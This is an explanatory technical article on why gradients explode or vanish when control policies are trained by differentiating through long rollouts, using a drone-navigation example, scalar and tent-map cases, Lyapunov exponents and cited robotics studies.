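# Exploding gradients in long policy rollouts and the optimisation of trajectory-level constraints

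## What does it mean to train a policy by differentiating through a rollout?

A policy is a function that takes a machine's current situation and returns its next action. One way to train a policy is to simulate a complete run, score the outcome, and use calculus to find how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would have changed the score. The calculation works backwards through every simulated step. Over long runs, its result often grows or shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, problems known as exploding and vanishing gradients. These are especially harmful when the goal is a condition on the whole run, such as never touching an obstacle or arriving before a deadline, because an early action can determine the outcome hundreds of steps later.

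### A drone crossing a room

Suppose a small quadrotor must cross a room, avoid a pillar and land on a pad within ten seconds. Its computer issues a new command every 0.05 seconds, so it can issue at most 200.

The *state* $s_t$ is the list of numbers that describes the drone at step $t$. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, trained a drone to fly to a target among obstacles and used 13 numbers: three for position, three for velocity, four for orientation and three for rates of rotation. The *action* $a_t$ is the command, in their case the total thrust and three desired rotation rates. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is a neural network that turns the state into an action, and $\theta$ stands for all its trainable parameters. It also needs to know where the pad and the pillar are and how much time remains, so count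 those as part of the state. (Real drones rarely have all of this. The policy that Azad, Huang and Li (2026), in *ClearNav*, trained for cluttered spaces has to find the obstacles in the image from a forward-facing depth camera.)

A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a starting state. It produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions. The number of steps is the *horizon* $T$, which is 200 here. Azad and colleagues count a test flight as a success if the drone comes within half a metre of its goal, as a collision if it hits something or leaves the arena, and as a timeout otherwise.

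### One function, applied T times

The whole rollout comes from one line:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi_\theta(s_t))$$

Here $f$ is the dynamics, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. We write $F_\theta(s)$ for the right-hand side, which combines the policy and the dynamics. The final state is then $F_\theta(F_\theta(\dots F_\theta(s_0)\dots))$, with $T$ nested copies of $F_\theta$ that all share the same $\theta$. Changing a single parameter therefore alters all 200 commands directly, and it also alters the later ones indirectly, because the earlier changes have put the drone in a different state.

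A recurrent neural network has the same form: it processes a sequence by repeatedly applying one layer to its own previous output. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) treats reinforcement learning, ordinary network training and learned optimisers as cases of a single iterated function. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Ma, Ni and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gradient through the unrolled dynamics equals the gradient through a recurrent network whose repeated cell is $f$. In practice, the designer of a recurrent network can replace a badly behaved cell, but a drone's dynamics are fixed, so someone training its controller can adjust only the policy.

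### Gradient descent and the backward pass

Training needs a *loss* $L$, a number that is lower when the flight is better. Suppose it sums a term $\ell_t(s_t)$ for each state, with a large final term for distance from the pad. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists the derivative of $L$ with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step against its derivative, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. The updated policy then flies again, and the process repeats.

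The crude way to find those derivatives is to nudge one parameter, fly the whole route again and compare. The policy of Azad and colleagues has about 2.2 million parameters, so each update would cost 2.2 million extra flights. *Backpropagation through time* gets all the derivatives from one flight:

1. Run the rollout forwards, storing every state and action, and compute the loss.
2. At the last step, compute how the loss responds to a small change in the final state. Call this list of numbers $\lambda_T$.
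3. Move back one step at a time with $\lambda_t = \nabla \ell_t(s_t) + J_t^\top \lambda_{t+1}$. The matrix $J_t$ is the *closed-loop Jacobian*: the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, including the effect that passes through the policy's reaction.
4. At each step, multiply $\lambda_{t+1}$ by the derivative of $f$ with respect to the action. The result states how the loss would respond to a change in that one action. Convert it into a change in $\theta$ through the policy network, and add it to a running total.

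When the sweep reaches the first step of the rollout, the total is the gradient. Step 3 has multiplied together up to $T$ Jacobians, which is where the exponential growth comes from. Ma and colleagues follow the common practice of leaving out the part of the Jacobian that passes through the policy's input, and they found that this did not affect performance.

For example, suppose the drone moves along a line and each command sets its forward acceleration. Adding 1 m/s² to the first command, with the others unchanged, makes the drone 0.05 m/s faster for the remaining 9.95 seconds, so it ends up about 50 centimetres further on. Adding the same amount to the second-to-last command moves it 2.5 millimetres further. One backward pass computes both figures, along with those for the other 198 commands.

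### Why people want this gradient

*Credit assignment* is the problem of finding out which actions produced a result. A method that receives only a final score has to try many variations to solve it. The backward pass instead calculates the direction in which to change each action and how much that change would affect the result.

Wiedemann, Wüest and colleagues (2022), in *Training Efficient Controllers via Analytic Policy Gradient*, differentiated through rollouts to train a quadrotor to follow random curves, and measured an average error of 5 centimetres. The error was 36 centimetres with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does not use the derivatives of $f$. Model predictive control, which solves a new optimisation problem before every command, had an error of 3 centimetres but took 5.2 milliseconds per command, compared with 0.17 for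 the policy trained by differentiation. *∇PO* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to imitate recorded human motion, and reached in 1.5 minutes a score that PPO took five hours to reach on the same graphics processor.

Both results come from differentiating through short stretches of a task rather than a long task from end to end. Wiedemann and colleagues trained on short stretches of flight, and their controller tracked worse when the stretch had fewer than 5 steps or more than 12. The humanoid training used windows of 64 steps and clipped extreme gradients. It used a *critic*, a learned function that predicts the future outcome from the current state, in place of everything after the window. Azad and colleagues send the backward pass through a whole unrolled flight segment, but they shrink the gradient on its way back because it can otherwise explode over hundreds of steps.

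### Where the derivatives of f come from

An equation is enough to model a drone in free air. Tan and colleagues treat the drone as a rigid body in which velocity changes position, thrust and gravity change velocity, and commanded rotation rates change orientation. They advance this model in small time steps and assume that the drone reaches each commanded rate within one step. Every operation in the model is smooth, so software can differentiate it by the chain rule. Azad and colleagues use a simpler model, a point mass whose orientation follows from the commanded thrust and heading.

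Modelling a machine that touches things takes more than a few lines of equations. A *differentiable simulator* computes both the machine's motion and the derivatives of that motion. In the usual design, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains, the program records each operation on a "tape" during the forward run, then goes through the tape in reverse, passing derivatives from outputs to inputs. Many popular simulators do not fully support this. Lu and Chen (2026) wrote their own engine for *∇Mimic* because they found that PhysX provided no gradients for a humanoid's contact with the ground, and that the standard version of MuJoCo offered only finite differences, which require rerunning the simulation with small changes.

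If nobody can write down $f$ or differentiate the program that computes it, a neural network can learn to imitate it. Such a network is called a *world model*. The procedure that Ma and colleagues describe, which has roots in work by Paul Werbos in 1974 and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1990, alternates between two steps. The first records real episodes and fits the network to predict each next state. The second unrolls the network in place of the environment and backpropagates through it to improve the policy. The derivatives are easy to compute, but they are the network's rather than the environment's. Lu and Chen computed gradients through a world model and through the simulator at the same points along humanoid trajectories, then compared their directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical. The directions agreed least where the simulator's gradients were largest. The median similarity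 was about 0.9, but it fell to between 0.39 and 0.67 among the largest 0.1% of the simulator's gradients.

### Two estimates of the gradient

So far the flight has had no randomness. Gusts of wind and deliberate variation in the commands both make it random, so we then minimise the average loss over possible flights. There are two main ways to estimate the gradient of that average from samples.

The *pathwise gradient*, also called the reparameterisation gradient or the first-order gradient, treats the noise as a fixed input. We write the action as a mean plus a scaled random number, $a_t = \mu_\theta(s_t) + \sigma_\theta \epsilon_t$. We then draw the random numbers once and backpropagate through the resulting flight as if it were deterministic. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (Deng, 2026) gives the full recursion.

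The *likelihood-ratio gradient* never differentiates the flight. It runs the policy, observes the loss, and makes the sampled actions less likely in proportion to that loss (or more likely, when the score is a reward):

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\Big[L \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The score function estimator needs derivatives only of the policy's probabilities, so $f$ can be a black box. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists "REINFORCE" as another name for this estimator.

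### Which methods can explode

Exponential gradient growth arises in methods that differentiate through the environment, whether the environment is an equation, a simulator or a world model. PPO does not do this. It refines the likelihood-ratio approach, whose formula contains a sum over steps instead of the product of Jacobians found in backpropagation through time.

Most reinforcement learning of language models also does not differentiate through the rollout. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus the text so far and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), with the reward arriving at the end. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) writes PPO and GRPO, a popular variant for language models, in a common REINFORCE-like form. Training differentiates the network's probability for each token it produced, but no derivative passes through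 the choice of one token into the next, or through a website or a tool.

Long horizons still hurt these methods by adding noise to the gradient estimate. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, point out that the sum in the formula behaves like a random walk, so its variance grows with the number of terms. If the terms are of similar size, a response a hundred times longer gives a typical spread ten times wider. This is far milder than exponential growth, but it is still a serious problem when, by Zhang's figures, a hard mathematics problem can take more than 30,000 tokens and a task with tools several hundred thousand. Li and colleagues also write of "exploding gradient variance" and show training runs that collapse after a sudden jump in the size of the gradient. This resembles the drone's problem but has a different cause and needs different remedies.

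### Constraints on a whole trajectory

People would state the drone's task as a set of requirements, each true or false of the whole flight, rather than as a sum of costs. A *trajectory-level constraint* is a requirement that has to be checked against the whole trajectory, because no step picked in advance is sure to settle it. For example, a drone that is clear of the pillar at step 80 may still hit it at step 81. Most of what engineers ask for takes one of four forms.

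- **Always avoid.** At every step from 0 to $T$, the distance between drone and pillar is greater than zero. One bad step makes it false.
- **Eventually reach.** At some step no later than $T$, the drone is on the pad. One good step makes it true, and the requirement leaves open which.
- **A total budget.** The sum of a cost over the flight, averaged over flights, stays below a limit: $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)] \le \xi$. The cost could be battery charge, or time spent within half a metre of the pillar.
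- **A required probability of success.** In at least, say, 99% of flights, the drone never touches the pillar: $\mathbb{P}(\text{every } s_t \text{ is safe}) \ge 1 - \delta$, with $\delta = 0.01$.

"Always" and "eventually" are operators of signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on numerical signals over time. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, define them together with "until", which joins two conditions, as in "stay above one metre until the pad is directly below". They also note that the policy's state may have to include a record of past events. If the drone must visit a checkpoint and then land, for example, its position does not show whether it has already made the visit.

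Budgets are the most common form of constraint in research on safe reinforcement learning, partly because they have the same additive structure as an ordinary reward, but they are a poor substitute for a required probability. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step spent in contact with the pillar. A drone that hits the pillar in 1% of flights and stays against it for 50 steps has an expected cost of 0.5, and so does a drone that grazes the pillar for a single step in half of all flights. A budget treats the two the same, though the second is fifty times as likely to crash. A strict enough budget does give protection, because the probability of any contact can never exceed the expected number of steps in contact. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to link the two kinds of constraint. Holding crashes to 1% this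 way would require a limit of 0.01, which would also rule out a drone that crashes in only one flight in a thousand but stays against the pillar for 50 steps, because its expected cost is 0.05.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) write budget and probability constraints in a single form, $\mathbb{E}[g(\text{trajectory})] \le 0$, where $g$ may be any bounded function of all the states and actions. They estimate its gradient by the likelihood-ratio method, so $g$ can be a yes-or-no answer. Backpropagation needs a smoother $g$, because a yes-or-no answer has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to replace the answer with a margin, such as the smallest distance to the pillar during the flight. The training algorithm in *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic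 Specifications* (2025) does this. It rolls a batch of trajectories forward for $T$ steps and averages the margins by which they meet or miss their requirement. It then combines the average with a cost on control effort and backpropagates through every step to update the policy.

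## Why does the gradient grow or shrink exponentially with the length of the rollout?

The backward pass multiplies one closed-loop Jacobian for each step it crosses. If every step enlarges a small deviation by 10%, a hundred steps enlarge it almost 14,000 times. Shrinking it by 10% per step instead leaves about 0.003% of it. Each Jacobian depends on both the physics and the policy, so the gradient for the same drone can explode under one policy and vanish under another.

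### The derivative of a late state

The product is easiest to see by working forwards, from a small change in $\theta$ to the change it causes in a late state. Changing $\theta$ affects $s_{t+1}$ in two ways: it alters the command at step $t$, and it has already altered $s_t$ through all the earlier commands. The chain rule adds the two effects:

$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta} = J_t\,\frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + B_t\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_t)}{\partial \theta}, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\frac{\partial \pi_\theta}{\partial s}, \qquad B_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

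The starting state does not depend on $\theta$, so $ds_0/d\theta = 0$. Substituting the equation into itself, step after step, gives

$$\frac{ds_T}{d\theta} = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \big(J_{T-1}J_{T-2}\cdots J_{k+1}\big)\, B_k\, \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_k)}{\partial \theta}$$

Each term gives the effect of one command, read from right to left. The last factor is the change in the command at step $k$ with the drone's state held fixed. $B_k$ converts that into a change in the next state, and the product in brackets carries the change through every later step. This product has $T-1$ factors for the first command and is empty for the final one.

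If the loss scores every state of the 200-step flight, the full gradient contains 20,100 such terms, one for each pair of a command and a later state. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) calls them temporal contributions. Those that span many steps contain the most factors, so they are the ones that explode or vanish.

### The case of a single number

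Suppose the state is one number, the action is $\theta s_t$, and the dynamics are linear with constants $a$ and $b$. Then

$$s_{t+1} = a s_t + b\,\theta s_t = m s_t, \qquad m = a + b\theta$$

With $b = s_0 = 1$, the final state is $m^T$ and its derivative is $ds_T/d\theta = T m^{T-1}$.

| $m$ | $T = 10$ | $T = 100$ | $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 24 | 1.25 million | $2 \times 10^{44}$ |
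| 1.01 | 11 | 268 | 21 million |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 37 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.003 | $2 \times 10^{-43}$ |

Most neural networks train with 32-bit numbers, which go up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. With $m = 1.1$, the derivative passes that limit at step 861, and the computer then stores it as infinity.

The factor $T$ appears because all $T$ terms of the sum are equal here. The effect of an early command is multiplied by $m$ more times afterwards, but a late command acts on a state that has already been multiplied by $m$ more times, so the two differences cancel. In most systems the terms differ greatly in size.

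### What the policy adds to the physics

The closed-loop Jacobian has two parts. The first, $\partial f/\partial s$, describes what happens to a small deviation if the commands don't change. The second describes the policy's response. The deviation changes the policy's input, which changes the command, which changes the next state. *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) identifies this second part as the difference between a feedback policy and a list of commands fixed in advance. Ma and colleagues leave this part out.

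Without feedback, the effect of a command on the position of a drone in free air grows in proportion to the remaining time, which is far slower than exponential growth. In the straight-line flight described earlier, adding 1 m/s² to the first command moved the drone 50 centimetres further by the end. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *Learn for Variation* for an aerial vehicle that collects data from users on the ground. With the commands held fixed, the product of Jacobians grows at most linearly with the number of steps, as long as the vehicle's data rate does not change too sharply with position. They note that the policy can amplify the gradient further, and they limit the gradient's size as a safeguard.

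Now give the same drone a simple policy that responds to its distance from the pad and its speed. One version accelerates towards the pad by 4 m/s² for each metre of distance, and brakes by 4 m/s² for each metre per second of speed. The other has the wrong sign and no brake: it accelerates away from the pad by 4 m/s² for each metre. Their closed-loop Jacobians, for position and velocity, are

$$J_{\text{towards}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.05 \\ -0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{away}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.05 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

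An *eigenvalue* is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. The first matrix has the eigenvalue 0.9 twice, and the second has 1.1 and 0.9. If we again add 1 m/s² to the first command, the final position changes by less than half a nanometre under the policy that steers towards the pad. Under the other policy, the formula gives about 2,200 kilometres. That figure is a rate of change rather than a forecast, and adding a billionth of that acceleration would move the final position by about two millimetres. A network with random initial weights may resemble either policy.

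Wiedemann and colleagues took the policy out of most of the chain by having their best quadrotor controller produce all the commands for a training stretch at once. The backward pass then crossed the dynamics at every step but the policy only once. With 10-step stretches, this controller had an error of 5 centimetres, compared with 12 centimetres for a controller that chose one command at a time. With 15-step stretches, the all-at-once controller failed on every test curve, while the step-by-step controller still followed 99% of them, though less accurately. Wiedemann and colleagues suspect that longer gradient chains caused the decline beyond 12 steps, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the step-by-step controller had the longer chain and kept working.

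### Exploding derivatives in a bounded system

In the scalar example with $m = 1.1$, the state runs off to infinity along with its derivative. The derivative can also explode while the state stays within narrow limits. The *tent map* takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it if it is at most one half, and otherwise returns twice its distance from 1:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 2x_t & x_t \le \tfrac12 \\ 2(1 - x_t) & x_t > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

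The result always lies between 0 and 1. The slope is 2 or −2 everywhere except at the peak, so after 50 steps the derivative with respect to the starting value has a magnitude of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Two starting values that differ only in the fifteenth decimal place end up far apart.

*Per Astronomix ad Astra* (2026), which presents a differentiable simulator for astrophysical gases, explains that derivatives can grow without bound even when the state stays bounded. Nonlinear effects keep the state within limits, but they do not limit the derivatives, which follow their own linear equations.

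The *largest Lyapunov exponent* measures the average rate of this growth:

$$\Lambda = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \big\lVert J_{T-1} J_{T-2} \cdots J_0 \big\rVert$$

The double bars denote the largest factor by which the product can stretch any vector. Over a long rollout the product grows roughly like $e^{\Lambda T}$. The exponent $\Lambda$ is 0.69 per step for the tent map, 0.095 for the scalar system with $m = 1.1$ and −0.105 with $m = 0.9$. It is zero for the drone without feedback, because the product grows only linearly. A positive exponent in a system that stays within bounds is the standard sign of *chaos*.

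The exponent also gives a timescale for the growth of errors. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses $1/\Lambda$, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7, as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) uses the time in which an error doubles. This was 46 steps for its simulation of the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of atmospheric convection.

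Changing the time step does not avoid the problem. Under the policy that steers away from the pad, deviations grow at a rate of about 1.9 per second, which multiplies them by about 190 million over ten seconds. Halving the time step doubles the number of Jacobians and brings each one closer to the identity matrix, so their product stays at a similar order of magnitude.

### Why the eigenvalues of single steps can mislead

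When every step has the same Jacobian, its largest eigenvalue determines whether the product eventually grows or shrinks. Along a real trajectory the Jacobian changes from step to step, and the eigenvalues of the individual matrices can then give the wrong answer. Consider two matrices that alternate:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

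All the eigenvalues of both matrices on the left are zero, yet every pair of steps quadruples a deviation in the first coordinate. A deviation can also shrink even when each matrix has an eigenvalue above 1. If one step doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by ten, and the next divides the first by ten and doubles the second, each matrix has an eigenvalue of 2, but the two steps together shrink any deviation to a fifth of its size.

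Metz and colleagues show that the eigenvalues approximately multiply from step to step if the eigenvectors barely change direction between steps. In general, the relevant quantities are the *singular values* of the whole product, which are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. *Gradient Flossing* (Engelken, 2023) uses them to define one Lyapunov exponent for each dimension of the state.

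The ratio of the largest singular value to a smaller one grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between their exponents, so a long product retains information about little more than one direction. For the drone that steers away from the pad, the ratio exceeds $10^{17}$ after 200 steps. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding error can be larger than the component in the weaker direction.

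### Contact and stiffness

A walking robot's Jacobian can be moderate for most of a stride and very large at the instant a foot lands. The geometry of an impact can be enough to make it large. For example, a small hard ball that flies straight at a round pillar with a radius of 25 centimetres bounces straight back. A second ball, flying one millimetre to the side, hits the surface at a slight angle. By the time both have travelled five metres back, they are 41 millimetres apart. One impact has multiplied the gap by 41, and a second would multiply it again.

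The stiffness of a contact adds to the effect. A simulator has to turn "not touching" into "touching" within some small distance, and the shorter the distance, the steeper the derivative. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, trained a humanoid robot in a simulator that scales each contact force by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa d}}$$

where $d$ is how deeply the two surfaces overlap and $\kappa$ is the stiffness. The steepest slope of this function is $\kappa/4$, so making the contact ten times stiffer makes its largest derivative ten times larger. Soft contact gives smooth gradients, but it also lets a simulated foot sink into the floor, and motions learned that way tend not to work on a real robot. Aditya and colleagues therefore kept the contact stiff and averaged the gradient over slightly shifted positions of the foot.

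### What vanishes in a stable loop

If the product of Jacobians shrinks to zero, the gradient as a whole need not do the same. Let the command be a constant $\theta$, and let the state lose a tenth of its value at each step: $s_{t+1} = 0.9 s_t + \theta$. The derivative of the final state is

$$\frac{ds_T}{d\theta} = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{T-1} = 10\,(1 - 0.9^T)$$

After 100 steps this is almost exactly 10, and it stays there however long the rollout continues. The last 22 commands contribute 90% of it, while the first contributes 0.00003. The derivative for $m = 0.9$ in the table above did go to zero, but only because $\theta$ multiplies the state there, and the state went to zero.

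Mikhaeil and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for the common types of recurrent network. If the network settles into a fixed point or a repeating cycle, the derivative of a late state with respect to an early one vanishes exponentially, while the gradient with respect to the parameters stays bounded. Training can therefore continue, but the gradient contains almost no information about how early actions affected late events.

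This information can be missing even when an early action was decisive. Suppose the drone passes to the left of the pillar and settles in a dead end, where it hovers until time runs out. No small change to its first second of flight would alter where it finishes, so the derivative is correctly close to zero. A large change, such as passing on the right, would have taken it to the pad. Between the two routes there is a starting direction at which a tiny difference determines which way the drone goes, and the derivative there is huge. Pascanu and colleagues argue that crossing such a boundary between final outcomes is enough to make gradients explode. A loop that is stable on both routes can therefore have vanishing gradients almost everywhere and exploding gradients at the boundary between them.

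### Measurements on simulated robots

Metz and colleagues examined the Jacobians of Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator Brax, under two untrained policies. One had ordinary random weights, and the other had the same weights multiplied by 0.01. With the ordinary weights, many eigenvalues of the one-step Jacobians had a magnitude above 1, the largest eigenvalue of the accumulated product grew exponentially, and the gradient exploded. With the smaller weights, many eigenvalues were close to 1, the product grew little or not at all, and the gradient did not explode.

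The simulator was the same in both cases, so the policy's weights made the difference, but the experiment does not show how. A policy with tiny weights barely responds to the state, which removes most of the second part of the Jacobian. It also barely moves the legs, which probably means fewer hard impacts. Metz and colleagues chose the second set of weights because it prevented the explosion, so the comparison does not show how common either behaviour is. Small initial weights also do not offer lasting protection. Engelken notes that recurrent networks whose gradients are well-behaved at the start typically lose this property as training changes the weights.

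Trained policies can be chaotic too. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) estimated Lyapunov exponents for seven simulated control tasks, using policies trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) and a controller that took no action.

- **No action:** the largest exponent was zero in every task.
- **Simple tasks** (moving a point mass, and balancing or swinging up a pole on a cart): SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, so nearby trajectories converged. Dreamer V3 produced small positive ones.
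- **Two-legged walker and running cheetah:** all three algorithms produced positive exponents.

These policies scored far above the passive controller. Yet when Young and Pugeault tilted the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start, its motion diverged significantly after 50 steps. The loop was still unstable after the policy had learned to walk, so the gradient through a long rollout of such a policy is likely to explode even late in training.

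### What recurrent networks could change and physics cannot

Researchers first met this problem in networks for sequences such as text and speech. Sepp Hochreiter analysed it in his 1991 diploma thesis, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published a widely cited account in 1994. Pascanu and colleagues later gave conditions for a standard recurrent network, whose Jacobian multiplies a weight matrix by the slopes of each unit's nonlinear activation function. The slope is at most 1 for tanh and at most 1/4 for the sigmoid. Multiply the maximum slope by the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, and long-range contributions to the gradient must vanish if the result is below 1, and can explode, but need not, if it is above 1.

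The most successful solution was to redesign the network. The long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, has a memory cell that passes its value from one step to the next. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that the connection from the cell to itself has a fixed weight of 1, so the gradient passing through it neither grows nor shrinks. Later versions multiply the cell's value by a learned "forget gate" between 0 and 1, which the network can keep near 1 while the information is useful.

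Gradients can still explode in recurrent networks with gates. Mikhaeil and colleagues proved that if a recurrent network, including an LSTM, has chaotic dynamics, its loss gradients must diverge as the sequence gets longer. The part of their theorem about Jacobians between distant states applies to any system whose next state is a function of its current one, including a drone under a fixed policy. A network built so that deviations can never grow exponentially cannot produce chaos, so it cannot reproduce a chaotic process such as the weather.

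We can't add a gate between a drone's velocity and its position, and Metz and colleagues warn that simulating gentler physics instead introduces a bias that could affect the policy's performance. An LSTM inside the policy protects the policy's own memory, but a change in an early command still affects later states through $f$. Wiedemann and colleagues tried an LSTM policy on their quadrotor. With stretches of 10 steps, its tracking error was 18 centimetres, compared with 12 for the step-by-step controller without memory, and with stretches of 5 steps or fewer it failed completely.

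Training can still adjust the policy's part of each Jacobian. Young and Pugeault added a penalty on diverging trajectories to the training of Dreamer V3, which made its closed loops significantly less chaotic. Engelken trained recurrent networks to keep several of their Lyapunov exponents near zero, where signals neither explode nor fade, and the networks learned tasks with longer delays between cause and effect. A drone's policy can't be adjusted as freely, because it must also reject gusts of wind. Stronger corrections make the effects of both early disturbances and early commands disappear faster.

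## Why is an exact gradient of a long rollout often useless for training?

Software can correctly differentiate through a 200-step flight and still return a gradient that doesn't improve the policy. The gradient's values may be too large for the computer to represent. They may vary so much between noisy flights that averaging over a practical number of flights doesn't give an accurate estimate. Or the loss may be so jagged that its slope at one point holds only over a distance far smaller than any useful step. Better arithmetic solves the first problem, and shortening the gradient helps when only its length is wrong, but neither helps when the gradient's direction is random.

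An "exact" gradient here means the derivative of the computation that the simulator ran. *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey by Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), explains that some simulators instead return the derivative of the equations that this computation approximates. It concludes that the choice between the two derivatives matters mainly when the simulator solves its equations crudely. Whether training works usually depends on the horizon, the treatment of contact, and how unevenly the loss responds to different parameters.

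### Numbers too large to store

In the scalar example with $m = 1.1$, the derivative exceeded the range of 32-bit numbers at step 861. Using 64-bit numbers, which go up to about $10^{308}$, postpones the overflow to about step 7,350.

In *Generalized Orders of Magnitude for Scalable, Parallel, High-Dynamic-Range Computation*, Heinsen and Kozachkov (2025) nearly removed the limit by storing each number as its sign and the logarithm of its size. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their logarithms, and the largest number that fits is about $e^{10^{38}}$. They multiplied chains of up to a million random matrices this way without failure, while the same chains failed early in ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Someone training a drone could use this method to get an accurate derivative of $10^{500}$, but would still not know how far to move the parameters.

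### When a shorter gradient is enough

*Gradient clipping* sets a maximum length $c$ and replaces any longer gradient $g$ with $c\,g/\lVert g \rVert$, which has the same direction. Suppose we train $m$ to reduce the final state $m^T$ of the scalar system. At $m = 1.1$ and $T = 100$ the derivative is 1.25 million, but its sign is right, because lowering $m$ always lowers the final state. If clipping limits each update to 0.01, ten updates bring $m$ down to 1, where the derivative is only 100.

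The tent map is different. Let $\theta$ be its starting value, run it for 50 steps, and take as the loss

$$L(\theta) = x_{50}(\theta) + \theta$$

The first term zigzags between 0 and 1, with about 560 trillion teeth. The second is a gentle ramp, so the way to reduce the loss is to lower $\theta$. The exact derivative is $2^{50} + 1$ on one side of each tooth and $-2^{50} + 1$ on the other. Only the 1 is useful, and it is added to a number of magnitude about $10^{15}$ that is positive for half of all starting values and negative for the other half. Clipped to a length of 1, the derivative is $+1$ or $-1$ about equally often, so the updates don't steadily lower $\theta$. An update of 0.001 also crosses more than 500 billion teeth, so it overshoots the valley that the slope pointed to.

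If we now add a random shift of up to 0.01 to the starting value and average the loss, the teeth cancel and the average is almost exactly $\tfrac12 + \theta$, a straight line with slope 1. The pathwise gradient also has the correct average, but each sample is still $\pm 2^{50} + 1$. Averaging $N$ samples divides the typical error by $\sqrt{N}$, so reducing it to 1 would take about $10^{30}$ rollouts. The exact gradients of individual rollouts are therefore useless for minimising the average loss, even though that loss is smooth.

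### Random directions in a 30-step task

In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) found something similar in a standard control exercise, where a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. Each attempt lasted three seconds, with ten commands per second. They fitted a probabilistic model to recorded attempts, simulated many noisy rollouts in it, and differentiated through them. An earlier study using this approach had failed, and its author had blamed local minima.

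Parmas and colleagues changed the policy's parameters gradually along one random direction. At each point they computed the average cost of 1,000 rollouts and its pathwise gradient. The gradient's variance was small at first, but further along it jumped to about 400,000 times its initial value. They calculated that an accurate estimate there would need about 400 million rollouts, and that following the gradient would in practice be a random walk.

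Parmas and colleagues used the same random numbers at every point, so each gradient was the exact derivative of the cost curve they plotted. That curve looked smooth because its ripples were too small to see. They also had good evidence that the true expected cost was smooth. When they measured its slope by changing the parameters enough to step over the ripples, the result agreed with likelihood-ratio estimates. Their version of these estimates differentiates the model only one step at a time, so it contains no long product of Jacobians.

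To find the source of the ripples, they plotted the remaining cost against the position of the cart and pole after the first step. Where the gradient worked, this surface was smooth. Where it failed, the surface was so erratic that averaging its slopes did not work, although averaging its heights still did. They therefore argued against treating exploding gradients as a purely numerical problem. Clipping prevents huge updates by shortening the gradient, but it does not make a random direction any less random.

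Some training runs succeed despite a region like this. Parmas and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. In one version of the swing-up task, pathwise gradients succeeded in 74% of runs, and an estimator that combined both kinds of gradient succeeded in 99%. Reusing the same random numbers throughout training, which turns the pathwise gradient into the exact gradient of a fixed objective, lowered the pathwise success rate to 23%. Those runs also allowed a different type of optimiser, so the drop may have more than one cause.

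### The loss surface of a simulated Ant

Metz and colleagues looked for the same effect in Ant, the four-legged robot whose Jacobians they had measured. Using 64-bit numbers, they moved the policy's parameters along one random direction with all randomness fixed, and plotted the loss for rollouts of different lengths. The curve was smooth for rollouts of a few steps and became more jagged as the rollouts got longer.

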